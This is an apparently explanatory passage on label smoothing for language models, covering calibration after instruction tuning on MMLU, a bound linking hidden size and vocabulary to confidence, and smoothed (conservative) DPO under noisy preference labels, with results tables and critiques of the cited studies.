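### Instruction-tuned language models

Instruction tuning trains a language model on example requests and responses so that it follows instructions. Lu, Huang and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning made open models overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then tuned three models on three instruction data sets, with hard targets and with label smoothing at α = 0.1. The table gives the MMLU results.

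| Tuning data | Model | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, hard | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral 7B | 57.9% | 59.0% | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 63.8% | 63.6% | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 52.8% | 53.2% | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Tulu 3 | Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |
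| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 65.4% | 64.6% | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.353 | 0.016 |

ECE also fell in every comparison on two other multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, and accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 points. After tuning on Alpaca, Mistral and Gemma 2 have the same six numbers on HellaSwag, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The table also lacks a temperature-scaled hard-target model, the baseline that smoothing usually failed to beat on images.

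The usual explanation, that smoothing makes the targets less confident, does not account for these gains. Smoothing spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, but a multiple-choice test compares only a few answer options. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a model that matched its smoothed targets exactly would give the right letter a probability of 0.9 and each of the other three letters 0.0000004, so its confidence among the four options would still be above 0.99999. The gains must come from a less direct effect, perhaps because smoothing limits how much logits grow during tuning.

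In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to versions of MMLU in 29 and 42 languages. They used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with two sets of tuning data. Smoothing lowered average ECE in all 12 comparisons. The largest fall was from 0.317 to 0.044, for Gemma 2, and the smallest was from 0.159 to 0.153, for Llama 3.1.

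In 8 of the 12 cases, the smoothed model was still worse calibrated than the base model before tuning. Huang, Lu and colleagues describe instruction tuning as harming calibration in all languages, but in their averages, Mistral's ECE on the 29-language test fell from 0.150 to about 0.13 after tuning with hard targets. They also note that heavy smoothing can reduce accuracy.

### Hidden size and vocabulary

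In Lu and colleagues' experiments, smoothing clearly improved the calibration of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but did much less for the versions with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Their explanation is that a small model with a large vocabulary cannot become very confident, so smoothing has little overconfidence to correct.

The argument starts from the model's last layer, which multiplies a vector of D features by a weight matrix to produce K logits. D is the hidden size. Let ρ be the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, multiplied by the largest absolute value of any feature. The length of the logit vector is then at most ρ√D. For a given length, the most confident prediction has one high logit and equal logits for all other tokens, with a gap between them of

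gap = ρ√D × √(K/(K − 1))

With a large vocabulary, this is practically ρ√D. The highest possible confidence and the lowest possible entropy follow from the gap:

r = (K − 1) × exp(−gap)

highest confidence = 1/(1 + r)

lowest entropy = ln(1 + r) + gap × r/(1 + r)

A smaller hidden size reduces the gap, and a larger vocabulary increases r. Both changes raise the lowest possible entropy. The mathematics is sound, but the limit matters only if real models come close to it. The table shows how large ρ must be to allow a confidence of 0.99.

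| Hidden size D | Vocabulary K | Gap needed | ρ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 128,000 | 16.4 | 0.36 |
| 2,048 | 256,000 | 17.0 | 0.38 |
| 4,096 | 128,000 | 16.4 | 0.26 |

Doubling the vocabulary raises the required ρ by only 4%, while doubling the hidden size lowers it by 29%. Vocabulary size should therefore have little effect on how confident a model can be. Lu and colleagues report no measured values of ρ, so it is unclear whether the limit restricts any of their models. Training can also change ρ, so a smaller model could make up for its hidden size with larger weights or features.

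The limit is even less relevant to a multiple-choice test. A model reaches 0.99 confidence among four options when the best option's logit is only 5.7 above each of the other three, regardless of vocabulary size.

Gemma 2 2B is a counterexample to the simple form of the explanation. It has a hidden size of 2,304 and a vocabulary of 256,000, yet it was the most overconfident model on MMLU and gained the most from smoothing. Lu and colleagues attribute this to softcapping, which squashes large logits towards a fixed limit, and argue that it allows the model to be more confident. But squashing makes logits smaller, and according to their theorem, smaller logits raise the lowest possible entropy.

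The closest test of vocabulary size compares the original Gemma 2B with Llama 3.2 1B, both with a hidden size of 2,048. Smoothing had less effect on Gemma, which has the larger vocabulary. But the models also differ in developer, parameter count and training data, so the difference could have many other causes. The comparison within the Llama family has the same problem, because hidden size changes along with parameter count and accuracy. No experiment varies hidden size or vocabulary alone. It is safer to conclude that smoothing helps less when tuning produces less overconfidence, whatever the reason.

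Label smoothing can require a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. Standard memory-saving code for cross-entropy stores only the labelled token's logit and a running total for the softmax denominator, but the smoothed loss also needs the average logit. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma 2's vocabulary, Lu and colleagues found that the ordinary implementation of the smoothed loss used 28,000 MB. Their own code used 1,164 MB and took about 30% less time, so memory need not rule out smoothing.

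### Preference training

After instruction tuning, developers often train a model on pairs of responses in which an annotator preferred one to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats each pair as a two-class example. It measures how much more the model has raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen reference model:

m = b × [ln(p(chosen)/p_ref(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected))]

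Here b is a fixed positive scale. The loss is −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and it keeps falling as the margin m grows. The smoothed version, conservative DPO, replaces it with the following loss, as given in *DARC* (2026):

loss = −(1 − α/2) ln σ(m) − (α/2) ln σ(−m)

This is lowest at a finite margin, about 2.94 for α = 0.1.

Label smoothing in direct preference optimization (DPO) is meant to limit the damage from wrong preference labels. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* that if a share q of the labels for a pair favours one response, the ordinary DPO loss is lowest at a margin of ln(q/(1 − q)). If 90% of people prefer that response, the best margin is 2.20. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, q falls to 0.74 and the best margin to 1.05. Smoothing with α = 0.4, which matches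 the 20% flip rate, lowers it further, to 0.59. As with other noisy labels, smoothing is more likely to help if the model memorizes individual wrong labels instead of averaging them.

Smoothing did poorly in a broad recent comparison. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the same preference data for one epoch. They then compared each method's responses with those of ordinary DPO on seven sets of prompts. A win rate of 50% means the method's responses were equal in quality to DPO's.

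| Model | Average win rate of smoothed DPO | Prompt sets below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.3% | 6 of 7 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 46.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.5% | 6 of 7 |

Two of the three exceptions were on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, so the wins of about 5 points there could easily be due to chance. The losses are consistent across models, but most are small.

One possible reason is that smoothing slows the model's movement away from its starting point. All three starting models were much worse than the models trained with ordinary DPO, with win rates as low as 4%, so moving further could have improved them a lot. Longer training or a different scale b might reduce the deficit. Win rates measure only response quality, so smoothing could still have improved these models' calibration.
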